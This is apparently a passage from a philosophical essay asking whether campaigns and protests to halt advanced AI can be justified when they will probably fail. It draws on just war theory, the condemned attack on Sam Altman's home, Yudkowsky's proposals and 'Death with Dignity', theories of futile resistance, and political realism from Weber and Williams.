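McLaughlin and Jubb (2026), in *Not just war*, doubt that this kind of theory can justify violent climate protest at all. They are responding to Andreas Malm, who according to the Sydney Review of Books accepts that moral pacifists are sincere but argues on strategic grounds that some kinds of violence are useful now or soon will be. Malm suggested that just war theory might help, and McLaughlin and Jubb test the dominant version, which justifies all violence by individuals' rights to defend themselves. They find two problems:

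- Defensive force is permissible only against someone who is liable to it, roughly because of their responsibility for a threat, and hardly anyone is responsible for enough of the harm of climate change.
- Violent protest is unlikely to be necessary to protect anyone, because it would not make any individual noticeably safer from climate change.

*Not Just War*, an earlier conference version by Jubb and McLaughlin, adds that the theory would seem to make police officers who arrest climate protesters liable to serious and perhaps lethal force, which is absurd.

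Their point about liability fits AI less well, because a few companies build the most advanced systems, whereas billions of people emit carbon. But their point about necessity does not depend on who is responsible. If rivals would continue the work, violence against any one company or person would protect nobody.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, called the attack "utterly indefensible" and was relieved that it had hurt no one (*FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home*, 2026). Prosecutors charged a man with attempted murder (OPB, 2026), and by July a judge had set a date for his preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026).

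PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of advanced AI, condemned the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). It said the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. The group also said he had no role in PauseAI and had attended none of its events. It argued that peaceful movements make such attacks less likely, because without them desperate people would act alone with nobody urging restraint. This is plausible, though one case cannot confirm it.

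All four reasons for the success condition apply to such an attack. It endangers people who have not agreed to the risk, including anyone else in the house, and one person makes the decision for everyone. If it fails to slow AI, it has put lives at risk for nothing, and other people suffer many of the consequences. Within a week, Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that two peaceful campaign groups were facing questions about it.

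Judged as an attempt to prevent a catastrophe, the attack would fail at least five tests of just war theory even if the danger from AI is as great as the most worried people believe:

- Legitimate authority: nobody had authorised a private person to use force.
- Last resort: lawful ways of opposing AI development were open, and many people were using them.
- Reasonable prospect of success: OpenAI and its competitors would have carried on without Altman.
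- Proportionality: the attack risked deaths and had almost no prospect of preventing any.
- Discrimination, the rule against targeting people who are not fighting: the target was a family's home.

Yudkowsky condemns the violence mainly on the grounds that it would not work. He thinks anyone can see this, while some people would find a moral appeal unconvincing. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut the company down, its owners would replace him. A reader objected that an attacker might think Altman is speeding up the race, and that removing him would therefore gain time. Yudkowsky's argument applies here too, since a company that can replace its chief executive loses little time.

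However, condemning violence only because it is unlikely to succeed would be less convincing to anyone who came to believe that some other attack would work. The failures to meet the criteria of authority, last resort and discrimination do not depend on that prediction. PauseAI's position, that violence against anyone is contrary to everything it stands for, is stronger for the same reason. Pasternak (2026) distinguishes three ways of framing violent protest: as retribution, as a fitting response and as protective harm. Only the protective framing obviously requires success. Someone who justified violence as retribution could ignore the odds, but would then be claiming the right to punish a person without a trial.

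### What the halt itself would cost

A halt would harm people who never campaigned for it. Patients might wait longer for new medicines, and workers and investors in AI companies would lose income. Lobbying itself does not cause these harms, but the success condition is relevant to them. A critic who says that a halt has no chance of success may mean that legislators will not pass it, or that it would not prevent dangerous AI even if they did. Because a halt causes these harms only if it is adopted, the morally important question is whether it would prevent dangerous AI once adopted.

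Legislators, unlike lobbyists, decide for other people, so the idea of trust applies to them almost as it applies to leaders in war. If they stopped AI development at home while it continued abroad, their citizens would bear the burden and might gain no protection. Yudkowsky raised this objection to a proposed national ban on new data centres, arguing that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from another country. The ban's sponsors later added a provision against exporting advanced chips to countries without similar rules. A halt that is unlikely to work may be unjust for that reason, but not because Congress is unlikely to pass it.

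### A treaty backed by military force

Yudkowsky proposed the most forceful version of a halt in *TIME* magazine in 2023, writing that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The 2026 essay explains that an international treaty would gather the specialised chips that train and run large AI models into a limited number of supervised data centres. Force would be a last resort after diplomacy had failed, and conventional weapons would be enough. Some opponents accused him of inciting violence, and some invented quotations to support the charge. He replies that lawful force, unlike an attack by an individual, comes from a few known sources, and that people can predict and avoid it. One reader objected that states can also use force capriciously, and that whether force follows known rules matters more than whether a state uses it.

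Publishing this proposal and carrying it out need separate judgements. A magazine article harms nobody directly, so the success condition does not forbid it, however slim the chances of a treaty. Yudkowsky also argues that being vague about force is dangerous, and on one historical view, Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he misread polite British warnings. But an airstrike on another country is an act of war, so the success condition applies to it as to any other.

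Yudkowsky's argument against lone attackers, that a ban on superintelligence must be effective everywhere, also limits when such a strike could succeed. He describes the strike as protecting a ban that is already working. If the United States, China and the other main producers of AI had joined, destroying one illegal data centre might keep the ban intact. If one of them had stayed outside and kept building, the strike would kill people and change little. The attacking states would also need good evidence about what the building contained and how quickly its owners could replace it.

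Proportionality is harder to judge. Yudkowsky's example is North Korea, which has about 50 nuclear weapons. He doubts that it would use them in response to a strike on a data centre, but would not let fear of that stop the strike. Suppose that a strike carried a 1% risk of a nuclear exchange killing 100 million people, or one million deaths in expectation. If the data centre had a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people, leaving it alone would mean 800 million deaths in expectation. A strike would then need only a 0.125% chance of preventing the catastrophe to save as many lives as it took in expectation. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.01%, leaving the data centre alone would mean 800,000 deaths in expectation, and even a strike that was certain to work would do more harm than good. People who accept the same rule can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about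 how dangerous the AI is. A government could also exaggerate that danger to excuse an attack on a rival, which is a good reason to require several states to agree on the evidence first.

The proposal is weakest on consent. Countries that sign the treaty accept its enforcement, but Yudkowsky would also allow strikes on countries that never signed. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that this "is not a treaty enforcement mechanism". States that carried out such a strike would need to justify it as self-defence because they could not rely on the treaty.

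### Harm and consent

For a given benefit, the more an act harms people who have not agreed to it, the more likely it must be to succeed. Consent comes in degrees. Activists who expect to go to prison have agreed to that risk, and they may take it even if success is unlikely. Citizens who oppose a halt have not agreed to the harm it does them, but they had a vote and can try to repeal it. Drivers held up by a roadblock had no say, though they usually lose only time. People who work in or live near a foreign data centre had no say either, and an attack on it could kill them.

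The rule permits futile resistance that harms nobody, which some philosophers defend for its own sake, including Lai and Flanigan (2026) in *Justifying Futile Climate Resistance*. Under the rule, a campaigner's obligations can also change while their demand stays the same. Someone may lobby for a treaty whatever the odds of getting it, but if they later advise a government on whether to enforce it with a military strike, they need strong evidence that the strike would work.

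## Can a campaign that will probably fail be justified by what it expresses?

In April 1943 Jews in the Warsaw ghetto took up arms against the Germans who were deporting them to the death camp at Treblinka. They knew they would almost certainly die, and one of their leaders said they were fighting for "three lines in history". Almost no one thinks they did wrong. Yet their uprising seems unjustified under the success condition, because they killed people with no reasonable prospect of saving themselves. Philosophers who reject that verdict have looked for reasons to resist that do not depend on winning. Such reasons, if they exist, might also support campaigns for measures that few people expect any government to adopt, such as a worldwide halt to advanced AI.

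Flanigan (2023), in *Futile Resistance as Protest*, explains why the puzzle is hard to escape. An act that cannot avert an attack cannot be necessary for averting it, so the harm it does is gratuitous, and it is hard to see how gratuitous harm could be right. The obvious solutions don't work well. Calling the fighters blameless still implies that they did wrong. Appealing to deterrence makes their case depend on an effect they had little reason to expect. Exempting hopeless cases from the necessity requirement would not explain why the harm in those cases has a point.

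### Defending honour

The most influential answer, which Daniel Statman published in 2008, keeps the success condition but changes what counts as success. In Statman's view, an attacker threatens the victim's honour as well as their body, by treating them as a mere thing. Victims who fight back show the attacker, themselves and anyone watching that they are not "passive objects to be trodden upon". Statman holds that determined resistance always achieves this, however hopeless it is otherwise, so the ghetto fighters succeeded at what they set out to do.

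A condition that every determined fighter automatically meets rules out little, but Statman's critics have mostly raised other objections. *Honorable Survivors* (Hereth 2022) asks what his view implies about victims who do not fight. If they lose their honour, they ought to feel ashamed, and other people may respect them less. Hereth finds this cruel to survivors of sexual assault, and it would be as cruel to the Jews who boarded the trains without fighting. If they keep their honour, violence was not needed to protect it, and the fighters broke the rule that a defender must use the least harmful means that would work. Some people might be unable to live with themselves unless they fought back, but Hereth replies that many others could live with not fighting, so this would not justify resistance by victims in general.

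Bowen, in *Necessity and Liability*, doubts that fighting back defends honour. Once an attack has begun, the attacker has already treated the victim as a thing, so the victim can only restore honour, not protect it. If restoring honour justified harm, a woman who met her attacker in a bar the next day could justifiably break his wrist, which looks more like revenge than self-defence.

Bowen also asks why anyone has to suffer for the victim to make a point. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had asked the same about punishment: if the purpose is to denounce a crime, why not issue a solemn public statement? Gandhi's followers asserted their dignity on the Salt March without hitting the men who beat them. Statman thinks someone like Gandhi is protected from degradation because he has stopped caring about honour, not because he is nonviolent. That reply doesn't answer Bowen's question, which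 is harder for campaigners than for the ghetto fighters because campaigners nearly always have a harmless way to say the same thing.

Flanigan adds a problem about proportionality. Most people think that even a grave insult does not justify violence. If threats to honour are that minor, they cannot justify killing. But if they are serious enough to justify killing, they should also make every ordinary assault worse, and victims could hit back harder than the physical attack alone would warrant. Statman holds that a threat to honour gets its seriousness from the attack that accompanies it, but only when the victim cannot stop the attack, and he admits that this is odd. Helen Frowe, who prefers to speak of moral standing, accepts that such threats can be very serious, but she then has to explain why people have underestimated ordinary assaults for so long.

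### Resisting without hope

Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, thinks that the puzzle rests on a mistake about what self-defence is. Defending yourself means resisting an attack, and you can do that without reducing the harm. In his example, a man has thrown Sally to the ground and is pushing a knife towards her chest. He wants it to enter exactly 20 seconds after she fell, so he pushes harder whenever she resists harder. Her resistance doesn't reduce the harm, but it would be strange to say that she isn't defending herself. Steinhoff concludes that self-defence involves no success condition "worth its name".

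Steinhoff also thinks that some supposedly futile acts are not futile. Statman imagined a woman with two bullets facing five attackers. Steinhoff answers that if she shoots two of them, she has successfully defended herself against those two. In the same way, a ghetto fighter who killed a soldier stopped that soldier, even though others took his place.

Steinhoff still limits the force defenders may use, but he bases the limit on unnecessary force on the safety of innocent people rather than the rights of a guilty attacker. Øverland (2011), in *On Disproportionate Force and Fighting in Vain*, thinks people may sometimes fight culpable aggressors with little or no hope of success, but that success matters more in war, because war normally kills civilians and soldiers who bear little blame. On both accounts, bystanders are the main reason to care about the odds. Most people still in the ghetto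 faced deportation and death whether or not anyone fought, so the uprising harmed them less than it would have harmed people who were otherwise safe.

### Resistance as protest

Flanigan agrees that the fighters did nothing wrong, but denies that they were defending anything. Flanigan thinks people who resist without hope are protesting, which means rejecting the wrong done to them, and that sometimes only an act can express this rejection. One example is Frederick Douglass, who as an enslaved young man fought back against Edward Covey, a "slave breaker" who had been beating him. Douglass told Covey that he meant to resist "come what might". Covey never harmed him again, but Douglass could not have known that would happen, and on this view he would have been justified even if Covey had won.

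Such protest is justified when it is the fitting response to the wrong, much as gratitude is the fitting response to kindness. A fitting response is more than merely allowed, yet it is not quite a duty. Nobody has to blame a blameworthy person, for example, though blame would be appropriate. To be fitting, a protest has to meet three requirements:

- It must be correctly directed, which means aimed at the person or group responsible for the wrong. Shouting into the void may bring relief, but it is not fitting protest.
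- It must be proportionate, so a violent reprisal for a social slight would not fit.
- It must be adequate, which means that it expresses enough. A quick "thanks" can be too little for a great kindness, and a quiet "no" can be too little for a grave wrong.

Flanigan uses the requirement of adequacy to explain why words are not enough. If protesters had to convey their objection in the least forceful way, nobody could do more than murmur. Victims may still do less than would be adequate, for their own safety or any other reason.

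Flanigan's account explains what resistance means better than it shows how far resistance may go. Flanigan treats fittingness as a basic idea that can't be explained by anything deeper, so people who disagree about whether a march or a punch is an adequate response to some wrong have little to appeal to except their intuitions. Some object that nonviolence is always available, but Flanigan suggests that it is usually gracious rather than fitting, and that victims need not bear its burdens to spare their attackers. Many readers will accept this about Douglass, but it is much less convincing when people disagree about whether there has been a wrong.

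Flanigan's *From Self-Defense to Violent Protest* applies the theory to politics. It considers cases in which someone, such as a state, forces people either to resign themselves to oppression or to fight back without reasonable hope of success. Flanigan holds that violent protest is sometimes permissible in these cases, but stresses that this is never a recommendation that individuals commit it. People who oppose advanced AI in a democracy are not in that situation because they still have lawful means, so the theory does not excuse acts like the attack on Sam Altman's home.

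### Words that will change nothing

Speech that harms nobody does not need an excuse, but there may still be no reason to speak when speaking will not help.

In "Self-Respect and Protest" (1976), the philosopher Bernard Boxill observed that people protest against wrongs done to them even when protest brings no relief and gets them hurt, and he argued that such protest is not only justifiable but required. A person who protests, he wrote, "expresses a righteous and self-respecting concern for himself". Vasanthakumar (2026), in *Repairing Self Respect*, notes that calm might seem a better sign of self-respect than protest, since a secure person does not crumble at an insult. However, calm can be hard to tell apart from resignation, even for the person who is calm.

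Boxill's argument is about people protesting wrongs done to them. *Symbolic protest and calculated silence* (Hill, 1991; first published in 1979) considers protest against serious injustice more broadly, when it offers no reasonable hope of ending the wrong or touching anyone's conscience. Some people feel that one cannot stand silently by. Others call such protest foolish and suspect the protester of wanting to look morally pure. For Hill, what is commendable about such protest is "the underlying values expressed", not the results the protester intends.

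Real examples seldom separate those values from a protest's results. *Radical protest and moral justification* (2025), a post on the Blog of the APA, cites the man who stood in front of the tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 and Bobby Sands, who died on hunger strike in a British prison. Both protests failed in important respects. The post's author considers them worthwhile anyway, but also notes that they inspired people around the world, which is itself a large result.

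Adams (1997) discusses a cleaner case in *Symbolic Value*. On 17 June 1940 the German theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer, who had publicly opposed the Nazis, was in a café with a friend when a loudspeaker announced that France had surrendered. The other customers jumped up and sang. Bonhoeffer gave the Hitler salute and whispered to his friend to do the same, because they would now have to run risks for very different things. He later joined the conspiracy against Hitler, and the Nazis executed him for it. Adams does not condemn the salute, but thinks that refusing it would also have been admirable, even though it would probably have done no good. He argues that a large part of being a good person is being for what is good and against what is bad, and that people do this partly through words and symbols. Someone who hides every sign of their opposition for long enough may start to wonder whether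 they are still opposed.

Adams also sets a limit. If Bonhoeffer's salute had been the only way to ensure that a plot to overthrow the regime succeeded, refusing it would have been irresponsible. A gesture loses its value when it harms the cause it is meant to honour too much.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick tried to build this kind of value into the theory of rational choice, in work that included his Tanner Lectures, Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*. In *The Nature of Rationality*, the book that grew out of them, Nozick proposed that a rational person maximises "decision-value", a weighted sum of three quantities:

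decision-value = (a × causal utility) + (b × evidential utility) + (c × symbolic utility)

Causal utility is the expected value of what an act would cause. Evidential utility is the expected value of the outcomes that the act is a sign of, whether or not it causes them. Symbolic utility is the value of what the act stands for. The letters are weights that express how much each kind of value counts.

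Suppose a campaigner leaves evidential utility aside and is choosing between a campaign for licensing AI companies, which scores 10 for its likely effects and 2 for what it stands for, and a campaign for a worldwide halt, which scores 6 and 9. If the weight on effects is 1, the halt has the higher total whenever the weight on symbolism is more than 4/7, or about 0.57. The formula makes the trade-off explicit but provides no way to judge whether 0.57 is too high, so people can adjust the weight to reach the conclusion they want.

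Nozick applied the idea to the war on drugs, among other things. A law can symbolize opposition to drugs whether or not it reduces drug use, which suggests a risk for any symbolic politics. Legislators might likewise pass an easily evaded ban on superintelligence because it symbolized safety, and then feel that they had dealt with the problem.

### Is anyone being wronged?

The Germans clearly wronged the people of the ghetto. It is less clear that AI campaigners have a wrong to protest against, because the harm they fear most has not happened and may never happen.

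They have a plausible answer. Exposing people to a serious danger without their agreement can be wrong even if no one gets hurt, as when a drunk driver gets home without hitting anyone. On this view, campaigners are objecting to what AI companies are doing now. Whether the companies are wronging anyone depends on how large the risk is, what their leaders have reason to believe about it, and how much the people exposed stand to gain. If Swante Scholz, the engineer who endorsed the ban bill, is right about where the current path leads, a protest at a company's gates opposes a grave wrong. If Amodei is right that companies can build advanced AI safely, the protesters, however sincere, may be accusing people of a wrong they have not committed.

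Campaigners who justify a campaign by what it expresses therefore do not need to show that Congress will listen, but they still need good reason to think the danger is real.

Campaigners who protest at AI companies or lobby governments can more easily meet the requirement to address the right people. A company is responsible for its own part even if its rivals would carry on without it. Flanigan thinks protesters may direct a protest at fellow citizens only if those citizens bear some liability for the wrong, and commuters have at most a very remote share of the responsibility.

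Adams's account does not require a wrongdoer. Someone can stand up for human survival by signing a call for a treaty, without accusing anybody. Adams's account therefore suits a demand for international cooperation better than Flanigan's model of a victim confronting an attacker.

Judging a protest by its adequacy causes more trouble with AI risk than it does in Douglass's case. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone may feel that letters and marches are inadequate and that only something drastic would do. Proportionality does not restrain them much, because they judge proportion by the same forecast. If they are wrong about the danger, they will also misjudge which protests are adequate and proportionate. This is a strong reason not to judge by fittingness alone how far a protest against a disputed risk may go.

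### Who pays for the message?

Boxill's protester suffers for speaking out, and Adams defines a martyr as someone who suffers a substantial loss for testifying. What an act expresses can be a good reason to accept such losses yourself. A campaigner may give up evenings, a career or even their liberty to make a statement that changes nothing.

Expressing a view is a weaker reason to spend money that donors gave to get results. It is a still weaker reason to delay strangers on a road, since the protesters could usually express the same view from the pavement.

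Symbolism cannot justify the harm caused by a halt itself either. It would not be enough to tell patients waiting for a delayed medicine that the law expresses society's concern about AI.

### Can people who want to win rely on expression?

Most people who campaign for a halt want to prevent a catastrophe, and they care about expressing their opposition mainly for that reason. Adams's limit therefore applies especially to them. If a campaigner learned that calling for a halt was making a catastrophe more likely, perhaps by driving away support for other safety laws, it would be self-defeating to keep calling for it out of concern for human survival. Campaigners can appeal to the value of expression when the effects are small or too uncertain to judge, but they cannot use it as a reason to avoid finding out what the effects are.

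Some of the bluntest campaigners justify their approach by its chance of success rather than by what it expresses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, calls for stopping the development of superintelligence. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) explained that it speaks bluntly because "we think it has the best chance of real success". It accepted that it might lose invitations in the short term in exchange for a reputation for straight talk. Evidence that this strategy was failing would therefore count against it, but would matter much less if the only aim were to bear witness.

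Some people have mixed motives, which is not a fault. An engineer may sign a letter partly because it might help and partly because staying silent would feel like complicity. It becomes a problem when someone switches between these reasons to avoid criticism, promising supporters results and then telling critics who ask for them that results were never the point.

### "Death with dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced in a post that MIRI had adopted a "Death With Dignity" strategy. He wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their makers intend. He suggested that, since survival was out of reach, people should try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. The title and a closing exchange about April Fool's Day were partly jokes, but the argument was serious.

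Yudkowsky measured dignity in humanity's log odds of survival, a definition that has nothing to do with honour. His appeal to dignity still sounds like Statman's answer applied to a whole species, in which those who cannot save their lives can still save their honour. He also wrote of what would look better "on our tombstone".

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The base-2 logarithm of the odds gives a score in bits, so each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, from 1:99 to 2:98. Raising it from 50% to 67% also doubles them, from 1:1 to about 2:1. Each improvement is therefore worth about one bit of dignity, although the first adds one percentage point and the second adds seventeen.

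Bits from different people add up. Starting from 1%, seven contributions of one bit each would bring the chance of survival to about 56%. The first, which raises it from 1% to 2%, looks almost worthless by itself, but the last could not raise it from 39% to 56% without the six before it. That is why Yudkowsky could say that enough dignity might mean not dying at all, though he told readers not to count on it.

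*MIRI's death with dignity but in 80 seconds* describes the proposal as a change of goal. The old goal, that humanity survives the century, is either met or not, and people who are sure it won't be met lose their motivation. The new goal is to increase the log odds of survival, which people can do to varying degrees however bad things look. This standard still depends on outcomes, so a noble act that couldn't affect survival earns no dignity, while a researcher's warning that a company ignores earns some because the company might have listened.

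Yudkowsky's standard can also support a campaign that will probably fail. Suppose that humanity's chance of survival is 10%, that a treaty would raise it to 60%, and that a campaign raises the chance of getting the treaty from zero to 2%. The overall chance of survival rises from 10% to 11%, a gain of about 0.15 bits, even though the campaign is 98% likely to fail. This assumes that a failed campaign does no harm and that the campaigners had no better use for their time. Either assumption can be wrong, so someone following the standard would have to check both.

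Yudkowsky did not want the standard to encourage desperate gambles. He told readers not to act as if an unlikely scheme were going to work just because everyone would die otherwise. He thought such schemes usually do harm, and that they draw effort away from people who might be able to use a real opportunity if one came. He also ruled out lying to keep up hope, because people who have been deceiving each other will find it harder to cooperate when they need to.

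Measuring progress in log odds has a drawback, though. Log odds and plain probability rank two projects the same way when the starting chance is known, but they can disagree when it is uncertain. Suppose a campaigner thinks humanity's chance of survival is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. One project would add one bit if the chance is 1%, and nothing otherwise. Another would add half a bit if the chance is 50%, and nothing otherwise. The first project adds twice as many bits on average, but it raises the average chance of survival by only about half a percentage point, while the second raises it by more than four. Someone who wants humanity to survive should choose the second.

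Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked hardest when survival looked closer to 50%, because effort made more difference then, and that he was now trying a little less hard. At 50%, a small gain in log odds increases the chance of survival about 25 times as much as the same gain does at 1%. Thinking in log odds can keep people from despairing when the chance is low, but they need the probability itself to decide how much a campaign is worth.

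Ladish accepted the aim of "dying with dignity" but found the phrase demotivating and depressing. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* proposes a phrase from card games instead. Outs are the cards that could still rescue a losing hand, and playing to them means making the moves that would win if one of those cards turned up. The two phrases are meant to recommend the same actions, but "dignity" is easier to misread, because a reader could conclude that a dignified gesture is enough. Adams or Hill might defend that conclusion, but Yudkowsky would ask whether the gesture improved the odds.

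## What do political realists object to in moralism?

When political realists criticise moralism, the habit of treating politics as applied morality, they still draw on *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture the German sociologist Max Weber gave to students in Munich after Germany had lost the First World War and a revolution had begun. Weber distinguished between acting to take a stand and acting to get a result. For example, two people with these different motives might join the same protests for years, but if they learned that the protests were making things worse, the one seeking a result would stop and the other would continue.

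### Two ethics for politics

A person who follows what Weber calls the ethic of conviction (also translated as the "ethic of ultimate ends") does what is right and leaves the results to God. A person who follows the ethic of responsibility has to answer for the results they could have foreseen. Weber imagines warning a committed syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist, that his action will strengthen his enemies and leave workers worse off. The warning has no effect. If things go badly, he blames the world, other people's stupidity, or God for making them stupid. He wants to keep "the flame of pure intentions" burning, through acts that make little sense judged by their chance of success and can serve only as an example.

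The responsible politician expects people to have ordinary failings and plans accordingly. Suppose a campaigner warns officials how powerful superintelligence would be, and can foresee that they will respond by trying to build it first. Under the ethic of responsibility, the race that follows is partly a result of the warning. The campaigner cannot dismiss it by saying that the officials should have listened more carefully, although they are also to blame.

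Weber did not think that responsibility supplied a rule for such cases. He argued that politics works through force and that no ethical system can determine when a good end justifies dangerous means. During the war, one group of revolutionary socialists preferred several more years of fighting followed by revolution to an immediate peace without one. Weber pointed out that every educated socialist knew the revolution would bring only a capitalist economy without its feudal remnants, and that even a firm socialist might refuse to accept more years of war for so little. His objection concerns the size of the gain and the harm of continued war, and he sets no minimum chance of success.

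Weber also softened the contrast between the two ethics. He suspected that nine in ten of the conviction politicians around him were windbags, but he found it "immensely moving" when a mature person who feels responsible for the consequences still reaches a point and says "Here I stand; I can do no other." For that reason he called the two ethics "not absolute contrasts but rather supplements" and held that only someone who combines them has a calling for politics. At the end of the lecture he compared politics to the slow boring of hard boards, and added that people would never have achieved what was possible if they had not repeatedly "reached out for the impossible". A campaigner for a worldwide halt could therefore quote Weber as easily as a critic could, but he thought nobody could prescribe for anyone else when to take a stand.

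### Williams's first political question

The British philosopher Bernard Williams took up the ethic of responsibility in "Realism and Moralism in Political Theory", an essay that Goodin and Pettit reprint in *Contemporary Political Philosophy*. He describes two forms of moralism, both of which start from a moral theory and then apply it to politics. The enactment model treats politics as a tool of morality. Theorists work out principles and ideals, and politicians try to realise them through persuasion or power. Williams's main example is utilitarianism, whose followers survey society to see how to bring about the greatest total wellbeing. The structural model uses morality to limit what politics may do. Theorists lay down the moral conditions under which people may exercise power over one another, as Rawls did in his theory of justice.

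Williams starts instead from a question he takes from the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes: how can people secure order, protection, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation? He calls this the first political question because people need some answer to it before they can solve, or even raise, other political problems. They have to keep answering it because order can always break down.

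Order alone does not make a government legitimate. A government that terrorises its subjects has become part of the problem it was supposed to solve. Rulers must be able to explain to the people under their power why that power is a solution, and successfully dominating them does not count as an explanation. Williams calls this the Basic Legitimation Demand. It applies whenever someone coerces others and also claims that they would be wrong to fight back.

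Williams gives the example of ancient Sparta, which enslaved the helots. In at least one period, Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war on the helots each time they took office. The Spartans openly regarded the helots as enemies and claimed no authority over them, so Williams describes the relationship as a kind of internal warfare. A state that claims a group as its subjects but leaves them no safer than enemies does not meet the demand. Williams adds that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the power being justified produced that acceptance, though he admits that it can be hard to tell when this has happened.

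Critics reply that Williams's own account relies on morality. The political theorist Matt Sleat argued that a duty to justify power to every subject presupposes that every person matters, which is a moral premise. In *Bernard Williams and the Basic Legitimation Demand*, Hall answers that rulers owe the justification only to those from whom they expect allegiance, so Spartan citizens could receive one while helots did not. This preserves Williams's claim that the demand for justification comes from politics itself, but it gives little protection to people whose allegiance rulers do not expect. Williams thought that helot slavery surely violated rights, but conceded that explaining why would take a longer account.

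Other realists differ over how much morality to keep. Raymond Geuss, who is with Williams the most influential realist, rejects what he calls "politics as applied ethics" and has expressed suspicion of judgements about what ought to be done in general. Jubb, in *Playing Kant at the Court of King Arthur*, objects that someone who really distrusted all such judgements would have no reason to let arguments, including Geuss's, shape their views. Galston (2010), in *Realism in political theory*, is more moderate and describes the core challenge of politics as "to overcome anarchy without embracing tyranny".

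### Why the complaint is not mainly about infeasible ideals

Jubb thinks realists' main objection to moralism is that it makes a "category mistake" by assuming that politics is about achieving the ideals of philosophers such as Rawls. Realists may well also doubt that anyone can achieve those ideals, but that is a secondary complaint. Even a general who was certain to succeed in imposing a perfectly just constitution would owe the people an explanation of why he may rule them.

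*Ethics, morality and the case for realist political theory* (Hall and Sleat, 2017) distinguishes three reasons people become realists. Some want political theory to be more practical and take better account of what is possible. Others think politics has aims, such as order, that personal morality does not cover. A third group doubts the prevailing kind of moral philosophy because it presents ethics as a set of rational rules and neglects the history and habits that shape how people live. Hall and Sleat place Williams and Geuss in the third group, though both also cared about what was feasible.

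The distinction is less clear in practice. In *Political Realism*, Jubb (2022) endorses Mark Philp's criticism of defining corruption as a failure of impartiality. In some countries the state has no effective bureaucracy and leaders can rule only through patronage networks, so telling them to be impartial amounts to telling them to govern in a way that is impossible there. This is partly a complaint about feasibility, but Philp's point is that the definition ignores the situation in which people have to use it. A campaigner could make the same mistake with a demand that was quite likely to pass.

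In *The limits of Bernard William's critique of political moralism* (2013), Hall questions how far Williams's critique weakens his opponents' position. Many philosophers who make moral judgements about politics, whom Hall calls political ethicists, can agree that order comes first and that history shapes which governments people find acceptable. Williams also warns against wishful thinking, accuses moralists of ignoring platitudes about politics, and has doubts about what theory can do. Hall finds these useful corrections, but thinks political ethicists can adopt them without giving up their approach.

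For example, someone terrified of superintelligence may convince themselves that a treaty against it would be easy to enforce, because they cannot bear the alternative. They can notice this, look harder at the difficulties of enforcement, and still believe governments ought to sign. If Hall is right, campaigners can keep their moral arguments and treat the realists' objections as questions they must answer. Three such questions arise for campaigns to slow or stop AI.

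### Who would act on the warning?

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, predicts that if campaigners convince the US government that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous for private companies, the government will develop it for military purposes. He says it has done this with every powerful technology whose importance it recognised in the past hundred years. The same researchers would then do much the same work for a different employer. Campaigners, by contrast, often speak as if a government that understood the danger would do what they ask.

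He supports the prediction with the history of the AI companies. The first investor in DeepMind, now part of Google, met its founder at an event run by the institute that became MIRI. The founders of OpenAI drew on Yudkowsky's arguments about how powerful machine intelligence could be. In 2013 Landau-Taylor asked two leaders of the movement, including the head of MIRI at the time, why publicity about the danger would not speed up the research, and both conceded that it might.

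This is good evidence that warnings about AI can attract people who want to build it, but weaker evidence about governments, which sometimes restrain a technology that they also value. A moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests began in 1958, while the nuclear powers were competing with each other, and a treaty banned such tests in 1963. In 2026, the US government restricted the release of some models while President Trump treated superintelligence as a race to be won. Much may depend on how much of the warning officials believe. If they believe only that superintelligence would be immensely powerful, they have a reason to race, but if they also believe that its builders could not control it, they have a reason to hesitate, since they could not rely on it as a weapon.

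Landau-Taylor also doubts that a delay would help. He thinks American institutions are in decline, so postponing superintelligence by ten years could leave a less competent government to deal with it. He recommends improving institutions in general. His argument assumes that a delay is valuable mainly because society would respond better later, but many campaigners want the time for technical research, whose results would accumulate even if the government got worse. He also saw no reason in January 2025 to expect superintelligence soon, a view that looks much weaker after the progress of 2026. If superintelligence is near, general reform may come too late.

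Weber warned that leaders depend on their followers, whose motives largely decide what the movement achieves. Landau-Taylor similarly complains that the AI safety coalition cannot control who speaks in its name. He says people with other aims took over the label "AI safety" so thoroughly that the original group gave it up.

### Whose ends would a halt serve?

The coalition agrees on little beyond slowing AI down. As Landau-Taylor describes it, some members want safety tests for models, which others denounce as false reassurance. Some want to keep the West ahead of China, and others want a treaty with China.

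Realists would say that campaigners can't ignore such differences, because a shared wish for humanity to survive leaves most of the dispute unsettled. People disagree about how large the risk is and what they would give up to reduce it. A parent whose child has an incurable disease may accept more risk from AI in return for a faster cure. A citizen of Taiwan may fear a Chinese lead in AI more than losing control of AI.

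The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an unusually pure example of the enactment model. He concluded that, for a utilitarian, it could be worth delaying new technology by more than ten million years to reduce the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. If civilisation could last a billion years, a ten-million-year delay would use up only 1% of that time. But few voters would accept both of the assumptions that Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, says this calculation depends on: that two galaxies full of people are twice as good as one, and that people alive today can be replaced by others without any real loss.

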